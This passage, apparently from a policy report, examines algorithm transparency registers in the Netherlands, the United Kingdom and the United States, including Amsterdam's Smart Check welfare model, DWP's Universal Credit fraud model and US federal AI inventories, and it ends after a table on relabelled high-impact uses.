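Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied that Floridi was praising what the registers might become. The cities chose what to list, and neither had listed any system for welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done some of the worst harm. The registers also covered only the cities' own software. Amsterdam's parking entry omitted the commercial scanning cars on the same streets, and an entry on crowd monitoring omitted that the police were testing face recognition in the same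 places. During 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from the register's front page, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why. They called it "ethics theater" to celebrate such limited openness while ignoring who holds power over whom. They also objected to Floridi's suggestion that the public feared something like the Terminator, since Dutch campaigners had just won a lawsuit against SyRI, a real system.

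They describe the first entries fairly, although the tool for finding illegal holiday lets is less harmless than they imply, because it directs suspicion at particular residents. They were less accurate in predicting that cities were unlikely to add the most sensitive systems. Amsterdam registered a welfare-fraud model in 2023, and at least one other Dutch city lists the software that advises its caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits. But they were right that readers of a voluntary list cannot know what is missing from it.

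### A national register that agencies join by choice

The national Algorithm Register opened in December 2022 with over a hundred algorithms from twelve organisations, according to Compact's *Beyond transparency*. Amsterdam merged its own register into it in January 2025. Public bodies choose whether to take part and write their own entries. They are advised to list at least the systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and those that directly affect citizens, but each body decides which systems those are. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, found that some municipalities list software for parking checks or for matching faces to passports and others do not, though nearly all use it. Parliament has discussed making registration compulsory for high-impact algorithms but has not passed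 a law, according to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*.

An entry in the Algorithm Register starts with the system's category, its status and any impact assessments. The agency then describes the system's purpose, the arguments for using it, the role of staff, how risks are managed, the data and the technical design, and gives a contact address. Agencies can leave fields empty. Amsterdam's entry for a face-scanning tool that helps prevent identity fraud classes the tool as "impactful", but the impact assessment field is blank. Agencies can also deliberately keep their descriptions general. The regulator ACM told Digital Government that it does this for some of its algorithms because full details could undermine its supervision of companies.

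The register grew from 1,034 descriptions and 471 affiliated organisations in July 2025 to 1,450 and 513 in June 2026, according to Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The interior ministry hopes to reach 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026. However, organisations count as affiliated once they sign up, and dozens of municipalities, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, had joined without publishing anything. The ministry has asked the government's internal audit service to find out how consistently agencies fill in their entries.

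The number of entries also doesn't show whether the systems are any good. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine algorithms, each at a different public body, for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Its auditors had to write the basic requirements themselves because the government had none, and six of the nine algorithms failed. The auditors could examine the systems directly, while someone reading the register has only the agency's description.

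### Who uses the entries

Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents for *Algorithm Registers* to find out what the Dutch registers achieve. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that publish entries, and others for oversight authorities and campaign groups that might be expected to read them. She found that public bodies disclose selectively and that neither the authorities nor the campaigners currently find the registers useful.

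But she also found a possible "disciplining effect" inside the agencies. Officials who have to describe their algorithms must first find out which ones they have, what the risks are and whether anyone has dealt with them. Nieuwenhuizen therefore calls the register a meaningful box-ticking exercise, though not a meaningful tool for transparency. This partly supports Floridi, since the benefit does not depend on anyone outside the agency reading the register. The evidence is modest, because officials who run a register have reason to speak well of it and interviews cannot show how many systems the agencies changed because of it.

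de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested a single entry on the kind of readers who could put it to use. The entry, from an unnamed Dutch city, describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organisations tried to map how the system worked and who controlled it.

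The entry showed that the city had assessed privacy and fundamental rights, but not when, who took part or what the assessments concluded. It also did not show how the city handled complaints in practice. One of the ombudsman's researchers said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and that ombudsmen care more about what happens to the citizen than about how the system works.

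City staff let de Troya and colleagues read the fundamental rights assessment itself. The form asked how the city measured errors, and someone had written that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Publishing the assessment would have shown critics that the city had no error rate, a fault they could have raised. The study involved only four outside readers and one system, so it is better evidence of what a reader can miss than of how often this happens.

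### Bits of Freedom's requests to ten cities

Bagchi bypassed the register by using the Dutch freedom-of-information law to ask the ten largest municipalities for their impact assessments of risk-profiling and fraud-detection algorithms used in welfare and enforcement since January 2022. The law gives public bodies four weeks to decide, which they can extend by two. The table shows the cities' replies alongside the number of entries Bagchi found in the register and the number on the official dashboard in June 2026.

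| City | Entries in Bagchi's study | Entries in June 2026 | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 | Documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 | Documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 | Some documents after seven months, too late for the study |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 | Documents, after the deadline |
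| Tilburg | 13 | 13 | No impact assessments to release |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 | Said it had no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | 15 | Said it had no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | 2 | No documents after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 | Documents on time |

The number of entries is a poor guide to a city's openness. Nijmegen, which had no entries, was the only city to answer on time, while The Hague had 37 entries and produced no documents. Eindhoven first said the request was too large to handle, then said a month later that it had no algorithms of the kind requested. Many of the cities struggled even to establish which high-impact algorithms they used, so any disciplining effect there was evidently limited.

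Some important systems were missing from the register. In 2024 the news organisation Follow the Money revealed that Breda had searched data on residents of poor neighbourhoods for signs of fraud and organised crime, and had then made intrusive home visits. The city admitted that it had continued despite knowing it had no legal basis. Rotterdam's audit office identified at least 60 highly advanced and possibly risky algorithms in the city, which had registered 18, so at least 42 were missing.

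Bagchi eventually received usable documents on eleven algorithms from four cities. Seven were meant to catch people breaking rules and four to help people, for instance by spotting debt problems early. Most applied simple rules, and none made decisions alone. The documents revealed weaknesses that the cities had an incentive to leave out of a register entry. In the minutes of a meeting about one anti-poverty tool, Amsterdam officials admitted that they were still looking for a legal basis and felt they were ahead of the legislature.

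Groningen's documents show what more useful disclosure would look like. The city uses an algorithm to help check whether welfare claimants have more assets than the law allows, and it evaluates the algorithm every year. The algorithm had flagged 24% of the cases in which the city changed, paused or stopped a benefit, and other sources had flagged the rest. Readers can weigh that gain against the number of people the city investigates needlessly.

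Bits of Freedom wants registration to be compulsory and cities to publish their assessments without waiting for a request. By June 2026, Breda and Nijmegen had registered algorithms. The group's criticism may have helped, but Nijmegen had announced in May 2024 that it would join, and registrations were increasing in many other places too.

### Smart Check and its critics

Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, came closer than most systems to what advocates of disclosure ask for. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and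 find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics such as postcode that can stand in for ethnicity.

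In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. The council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. The developers dropped year of birth and some other variables in response, but the city went ahead. Its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project.

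Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, objected in early 2023 that nobody could engineer fairness into such a system. If the developers corrected a bias against migrants in general, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases would be hard to detect. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

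Around then the city submitted Smart Check to the register. It also released code and documents to Lighthouse Reports as soon as the newsroom asked. Lighthouse Reports writes in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that this surprised its reporters, because other agencies had stonewalled them for months or years. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests on its own computers and sent back totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, the arrangement let outsiders test a welfare model without seeing applicants' records.

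### How the bias changed direction

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that out of every 1,000 applicants without Dutch nationality, the original model flagged about 530, 177 of them wrongly. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged about 346, 137 of them wrongly. Applicants without Dutch nationality were therefore about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation.

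Another measure gives the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 33% of those without Dutch nationality (177 of 530) and 40% of the Dutch (137 of 346). The city chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible but political, and readers cannot see it in a register entry that describes a model only as treating groups "more equally".

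The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other applicants, they did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the nationality bias, though it widened a gap that disadvantaged parents. The table shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

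| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better at picking out the applications that needed investigation. One likely reason for the extra flags is that more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people, but that would not explain why the bias had reversed.

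Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favorable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing because the newsroom published its data and code. Both accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, which was the deciding factor.

None of this appears in the Algorithm Register. The entry for Smart Check, oddly translated as *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. But its text, last changed in September 2025, still repeats the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. A reader can learn that Amsterdam stopped using the model but not why, and an official considering a similar model in another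 city could find the entry encouraging.

### Who stopped Smart Check

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The project manager had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model. The council endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

The first three of the five steps happened, but mostly not as the pressure argument describes. The city disclosed its plans and capable readers studied them, but those readers, the Participation Council and de Zwart, received the plans directly as advisers and did not need the register. Both raised serious objections of principle, while the city's own staff measured the biases that ended the project. Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for. But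 the newsroom and its partners published their investigation in June 2025, a year and a half after the city had dropped the model.

Nobody penalized the city in the fourth step. No court ruled against it, and the alderman himself decided to stop. But he later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me about that", according to the Pulitzer Center. The childcare scandal had made such criticism easy for a Dutch politician to imagine. This is good evidence that expected pressure can change a decision, at least where the agency has tested its system and a politician has to answer for the results.

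The city's audit office had also pressed the executive to take responsibility. Its 2023 report on three algorithms criticised the city's leaders for leaving others to make hard choices about whether to use an algorithm, and Bagchi writes that Smart Check prompted this criticism. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), dated 10 October, the executive accepted all five of the office's recommendations and promised to decide on high-risk algorithms itself and improve the register. De Zwart formally advised the city to abandon Smart Check in early November, and the alderman abandoned it a few weeks later. The timing suggests that both had some influence, but the alderman's stated reason was the risk of discrimination that the pilot had failed to rule out.

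Smart Check cost Amsterdam roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. When the city ended it, applications went back to caseworkers, who by the city's own measurements were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

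## The United Kingdom's transparency records

British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024, whereas Dutch agencies join their national register by choice. The British records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government launched in November 2021 after promising more openness about algorithms in a national action plan, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. The official *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives the two usual reasons for disclosure, saying that records should enable public scrutiny and build confidence in the government and its use of technology.

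### What a record contains

The standard is a template that a public body fills in for each tool. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* links to the template and to a public repository of finished records. A record opens with a short summary and a contact address. It then names the team responsible and any supplier, and explains the tool's purpose, how staff use it, what training they need and how people can appeal. The technical part covers the model, its performance and its data, and a final part covers risks and impact assessments. The template covers considerably more than Canada's register does.

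The tools vary widely in how much they matter to people. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions records for the supercomputer that produces the national weather forecast, a program that decides which vehicle-testing garages inspectors should visit first, and software that Camden Council in London uses to spot tenants falling behind on rent.

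### Which tools need one

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) binds all central government departments and agencies that provide frontline services or deal routinely with the public. Councils like Camden may publish records but don't have to.

Once a tool reaches the pilot stage, it needs a record if it interacts directly with the public, as a chatbot does, or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. Tools that score or sort cases count, even if an official makes the final decision. So does software that digitises handwritten application forms, because applicants could lose out if it misreads their writing. Departments need not report chatbots that serve only staff, models that forecast demand for a service, or civil servants' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

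The policy also covers tools that summarise submissions from members of the public for officials who use the summaries to make decisions. Its example is a public consultation, but the description closely fits the Home Office's asylum tool, which still had no transparency record in October 2026.

To decide what to withhold, officials consider how they would answer a freedom-of-information request for the complete record. They publish what they would release and remove or obscure what they would redact. If they would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing, though the policy says this should be rare. The policy also warns departments against citing commercial secrecy too freely and advises them to tell companies about the standard when inviting bids.

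These rules are reasonable, but they mean outsiders can't tell why a record is missing. The tool may be secret, the department may have judged it out of scope, or perhaps nobody has written the record yet. A department could remove much of this doubt by publishing the number of tools it has exempted, without naming them.

A department that fails to publish breaks government policy but not the law. In a February 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said the government enforces the policy by requiring teams to promise to publish a record before they receive funds for a tool within the scope. He mentioned no penalty for breaking that promise. A check on spending is also likely to miss tools that need no new budget, such as older software or an AI feature that a vendor adds to an existing product.

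### From seven records to 125

Few bodies took part while the standard was voluntary. In March 2024, more than two years after the launch, the repository held seven records. Computer Weekly reports that only eight of 32 organisations answering a survey by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, said they always or usually complied with the standard. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% of government bodies in the same survey had already deployed AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it, so a lack of AI does not explain the low participation.

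The government made the standard mandatory in February 2024, beginning with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. By January 2025 there were only 33 records. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published that March, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, criticised the slow progress. It said too few departments were being open about their algorithms and asked for an update on compliance within six months, as The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit* reports. The government replied in July and September, and the science department's most senior official wrote to the committee again in November.

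The number of records rose to 55 in April 2025, according to Think Digital Partners' *Lifting the veil* (2025), and to more than 70 by July. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which may be more recent, counts 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

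The committee probably deserves some credit for the increase, since it could summon senior officials and kept asking about compliance. But the Government Digital Service had been helping departments list their tools since March 2024, so many of the records might have appeared anyway. The committee's main complaint was also about the number of records, which a department can increase without revealing anything embarrassing.

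### How the government met its pledge without a full list

The government promised that by the end of 2025 departments would publish a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. The Government Digital Service marked the pledge as met in December and wrote that this "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. But in February 2026 Murray told Parliament that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool".

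Murray's description is more accurate, because the pledge was much narrower than a full list. It excluded the agencies attached to departments, many of which deal with the public every day. It also excluded tools that departments adopted or discovered after March 2025, a long gap when AI is spreading this quickly. Departments searched for their own tools and decided which ones influenced decisions, so a department that searched badly had fewer records to write. The Home Office had piloted its asylum tool before the deadline. It may have left the tool out because the pilot had ended, or because it judged the tool out of scope or claimed an exemption. Any of these reasons would be compatible with the pledge.

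Even a complete set of records would not be a list of AI models. Each record describes a tool, which may contain several models, and staff may also use the same model for work that needs no record. In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the use of AI models was not centrally tracked.

Individual departments can evidently find this out when asked. That month the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, whether it used any open-weight model from a developer based in China. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model. The department replied eight days later that it did not (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). An MP who wanted the same answer for the whole government would have to ask every department.

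Ministers nevertheless offer the records as a substitute for an inventory. When asked in early February 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, Murray pointed to the standard, in an answer that Parallel Parliament also reproduced. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reports that another minister, Feryal Clark, did the same in 2025 when asked which language models the public sector used. Readers cannot fully answer either question from the records, because the policy deliberately excludes most internal use.

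### What one record reveals

One of the most sensitive tools in the repository is a DWP model that looks for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age, and an advance is a loan that helps new claimants until their first payment. The model uses past cases to pick out higher-risk requests, and an employee then reviews each one and approves or declines it.

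DWP's published record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes several sensible safeguards. Employees receive a mixture of high-risk and control-group requests. They see no risk score and do not know that the model chose the case, so they have less reason to assume that the claimant is dishonest. A claimant who is refused can ask again, and refusal does not automatically end the underlying claim for Universal Credit. The department also checks regularly for unfair treatment and delays to legitimate requests.

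A researcher can learn from this how the department tries to limit the model's influence and which documents to request next. But the list of safeguards gives no results from the fairness checks and does not compare the two kinds of referral. That comparison would help show whether the model works. Suppose the control group is a random sample and employees decline 10% of the high-risk requests. If they decline 9% of the control group, the model is hardly better than picking requests at random. If they decline only 1%, the model is finding many more suspicious cases than random selection would.

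Claimants learn less from the records than researchers do, because the records describe tools and not individual cases. A claimant cannot look up whether the model flagged their request. The employee handling the request cannot tell them either, because employees are not shown this information, as a safeguard against bias.

### What freedom-of-information requests revealed

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had been asking about DWP's automated systems since before the model was public, but the department refused to give details in response to many freedom-of-information requests. The department then confirmed in its accounts in July 2022 that it used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud, according to the charity's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The charity believes this was the first confirmation.

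In response to a later request, the department released its 11-page fairness analysis. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department said it had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Tech Monitor adds that the department had not tested for bias by race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment.

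A statistically significant disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may be small. The model scores almost a million requests a year. If it flagged 2.0% of one group of 500,000 people and 2.1% of another, the difference would be significant, though it would affect only one person in a thousand. Critics therefore need to know the size of each gap and how many people in each group the model wrongly flags. The department needs the same figures to support its reassurance, and it could offer none for the characteristics it had not tested.

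The department's main defence is that a person always makes the decision. This protects claimants from an automatic refusal, but not from being singled out for a check. An honest claimant whom the model flags may wait longer for an advance, and people who need one are usually already short of money.

Campaigners used what they learned to press the department. In August 2024 the Public Law Project sent it a formal legal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, another charity, arguing that the department's use of automation to suspend payments and sort advance requests was unlawful (Public Law Project, 2024). The Public Accounts Committee drew on the Public Law Project's evidence when it concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". In response, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's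 *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

DWP published a new assessment in July 2025, covering the year to March. *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) weighs the statistical results against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and any delays, and describes the model as effective. This sequence nearly fits the argument for public pressure, because a specialist reader obtained a document, identified a fault and took it to a parliamentary committee that the department had to answer. But the department promised to disclose more about the model, not to change it.

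Later figures raise doubts about whether the model is worth its costs. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that it led to about 2,300 refusals a year over three years, equal to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances the department paid in 2024–25. Those advances were worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. If the refused requests were of average size, the model prevented about £1.3 million of payments a year. This is a rough estimate, because fraudulent requests may be larger than average and the checks may deter others. Still, a reader could judge the model much better from these figures than from a list of safeguards.

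The department has continued to resist some disclosures. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret, and internal analyses also found disparities in other fraud models it was piloting. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group, campaigns against such systems but bases these findings on the department's own documents.

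### The evaluation of public trust

In 2025 the Government Digital Service said it would assess whether the records were achieving their original aims. It reports that in March 2026 it completed an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding of, and trust in, the government's use of algorithms. Its public roadmap describes the method in one sentence, as an analysis of published records, and says the work "provided insights" for future policy without saying what they were.

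An analysis of the records alone could show whether they are complete and plainly written, but finding out whether they increase trust in the government would require asking people before and after they read a record, or comparing readers with non-readers as the Dutch survey experiments did. The absence of results is also awkward for a scheme meant to promote openness. If the evaluation found that few members of the public read the records, publishing this would help the government decide whether to rewrite them for ordinary readers or aim them at specialists.

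### The critics and the government's reply

In September 2026 Open Rights Group published a report by the human rights scholar Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, with forewords by Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs. *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* summarises the report's argument that public bodies buy AI with too little scrutiny, become dependent on a few large American companies and leave people "in the dark about how life-changing decisions are being made". The group cites about 1,500 public AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion, and wants binding regulation based on human rights.

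That figure is far higher than the number of records, but the two are not directly comparable. One tool can involve several contracts, and many contracts will be for internal software or for public bodies that the mandate does not cover. The group's claim that Britain lacks effective binding rules is better supported. The recording standard requires a department to describe a tool, but a department could publish a complete and honest record of a discriminatory tool and keep using it. Equality and data protection law might forbid the tool, but somebody would still have to bring a case or persuade a regulator to act.

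That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting their rights, and called for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

The government defends limiting the scheme on grounds of security and workload. Detailed records could help people evade a fraud check or attack a system, and the science department has been studying how to balance openness against cyber threats. Officials excluded small agencies with little public contact to spare them a search for tools they probably don't have. The government based the exemptions on freedom-of-information law partly because civil servants already know it, and in May 2025 it simplified the template to save drafting time.

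Security is a weak reason to withhold fairness results, since DWP has now published an assessment of a fraud model that is still running. Bodies that have published records average fewer than two each, so writing the records cannot be much of a burden, though finding every tool in a large department takes more effort.

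## United States federal inventories of AI use

The US government asks most federal agencies for a full list of their AI every year, including tools that only staff use, whereas Britain's central government does not keep a full list. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2020 that told agencies to inventory their uses of AI. Congress later wrote the duty into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation law for 2023, so a president cannot end it by executive order alone.

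The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the inventory questions. In March 2024, under President Biden, it issued memorandum M-24-10, which required safeguards for the riskiest uses of AI. In April 2025, the second Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which keeps the inventories and many of the safeguards.

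### What agencies must report

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most research, except research meant to produce a tool for the agency. Like the Canadian and Californian rules, OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only applies fixed rules written by people.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether it belongs. They may withhold information that freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure, but they must publish the rest of the entry. They may not withhold a use because the public never encounters it, to hide a breach of the law, or to avoid embarrassment. On paper, this is stricter than the British policy, which requires no record for most internal tools.

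The heaviest duties apply to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, access to services or safety. M-25-21 lists 15 areas in which OMB presumes that such AI is high-impact, including asylum, benefit fraud and predictions of reoffending. An agency that disagrees about a particular use must explain why in writing. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. For each one, the agency must:

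- test the system before launch;
- complete an impact assessment, which a colleague outside the project reviews and an official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for harmful effects;
- train the staff who act on its output;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

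Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the two memoranda and finds that the second dropped the duty to notify the public in plain language and the option to opt out. The second memorandum also relies more on appeals after a harmful decision and less on preventing discrimination beforehand.

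Outsiders have few means of enforcing these duties. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish the impact assessments. In the inventory, they report only whether they have completed an assessment. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a system probably could not sue an agency just for skipping the assessment.

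### Why the totals differ

The number of entries has grown fivefold in two years. The last column of the table shows how many uses agencies labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and how many they labelled high-impact in 2025.

| Inventory | Entries | Data fields | Entries in the riskiest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 | 445 (12%) |

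Some reports give a 2024 total of 1,757. According to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024), that was the count in December 2024, when 37 agencies had reported. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives the higher total, which covers the 41 agencies that had reported by 23 January. Between the two counts, the number of uses in the riskiest category rose from 227 to 351. The increase of 124 equals the number listed for the Justice Department, so the department was probably one of the late agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a growth rate of 105%, measured from the earlier total, but growth from the later total is 69%.

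Even the lower figure reflects changes in reporting as much as changes in AI use. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA had begun to include research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the number of entries grew by about 51%.

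Early inventories were also unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report for Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Some agencies had not said what stage their systems had reached, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their inventories. In a separate report, it told the Department of Homeland Security to start checking the accuracy of its entries. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, more than five years after the executive order, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

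### Matching entries without stable identifiers

To know whether an agency has made a system safer, a reader has to find the same system in successive inventories. This is hard because the public file for 2024 has no identification numbers, 704 entries in the 2025 file lack one, and agencies often rename their systems.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the links in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. A palimpsest is a manuscript page that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the older text. Three of the four researchers had also studied Canada's register.

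They first paired entries from the same agency whose titles were identical or nearly so. They then gave every remaining pair a similarity score from 0 to 1, weighted 72% on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the office, and used an algorithm to pick the best set of one-to-one matches. Dipto Das checked the most promising candidates by hand. Das accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, though they scored only 0.51, and rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

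This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, of which 170 relied on Das's judgement. Only 150 systems could be followed through all three years. About 800 entries from 2024 had no match because the agency had either dropped the system or changed its name or description too much. The findings therefore describe systems that were fairly easy to recognise, and the unmatched ones may have changed more.

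The researchers compared answers only when the rules required them in both 2024 and 2025, since a blank could otherwise mean that an agency no longer had to answer. This makes the comparison fair but leaves few cases on the most important questions. Agencies had to say in both years how they had obtained 548 of the matched systems, but had to report on impact assessments in both years for only 26. For nine of those 26, agencies gave an answer in 2024 but left it blank in 2025.

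Much of this work would have been unnecessary if agencies had published the identifier they give OMB for each use, but OMB's guidance lets them delete that column from the public version.

### How the questions changed

OMB changed its questions each year. For 2025 it removed a question about whether documentation, such as performance figures and intended use, was available for review inside the agency. In 2024 only 17% of entries had reported complete documentation. OMB also removed questions about whether a high-risk system could act without direct human involvement, notifying people, letting them opt out, and reducing differences in performance between demographic groups.

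The new form has some advantages. OMB added questions about operator training and fail-safes, and agencies left far fewer answers blank. In 2024, about one in five entries that had to say who developed the system left this out, compared with under 3% in 2025. Nearly every entry now names a type of AI, though agencies choose from a list of broad labels such as "classical machine learning", whereas in 2023 some named the actual method. The questions about training and fail-safes also bear on human control, but the removed question would have shown where even a well-trained operator has no chance to stop a system that acts alone.

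Agencies now report common office software in a separate file. Each agency certifies once which of 20 everyday tasks, such as sorting email, drafting documents or summarising long reports, it performs with commercial AI. OMB says AI has become so widespread in commercial products that reporting every instance would be "impracticable". That is sensible, since 37 of the 45 agencies in the file named Microsoft Copilot, and a separate entry for each use of it would make the most important systems hard to find.

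However, Das and colleagues point out that the file doesn't cover the data these tools use or how staff oversee them. One of the 20 tasks is transcribing or summarising a virtual interview, which is close to what Britain's asylum tool does. An American agency would have to list such a tool individually if it judged the use high-impact, but it might conclude that the use doesn't qualify because a summary is not a principal basis for the decision.

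### The label decides which questions apply

In 2025 agencies had to answer the questions about testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed uses labeled high-impact. Agencies assign that label themselves, so they can remove these questions from an entry by changing the label, without changing the system.

Das and colleagues found 272 matched uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. The table shows what became of them.

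| Label in 2025 | Matched uses | What the agency must explain |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | How it manages the risks, once the system is deployed |
| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | 16 | Why the presumption is wrong |
| Not high-impact | 28 | Nothing |

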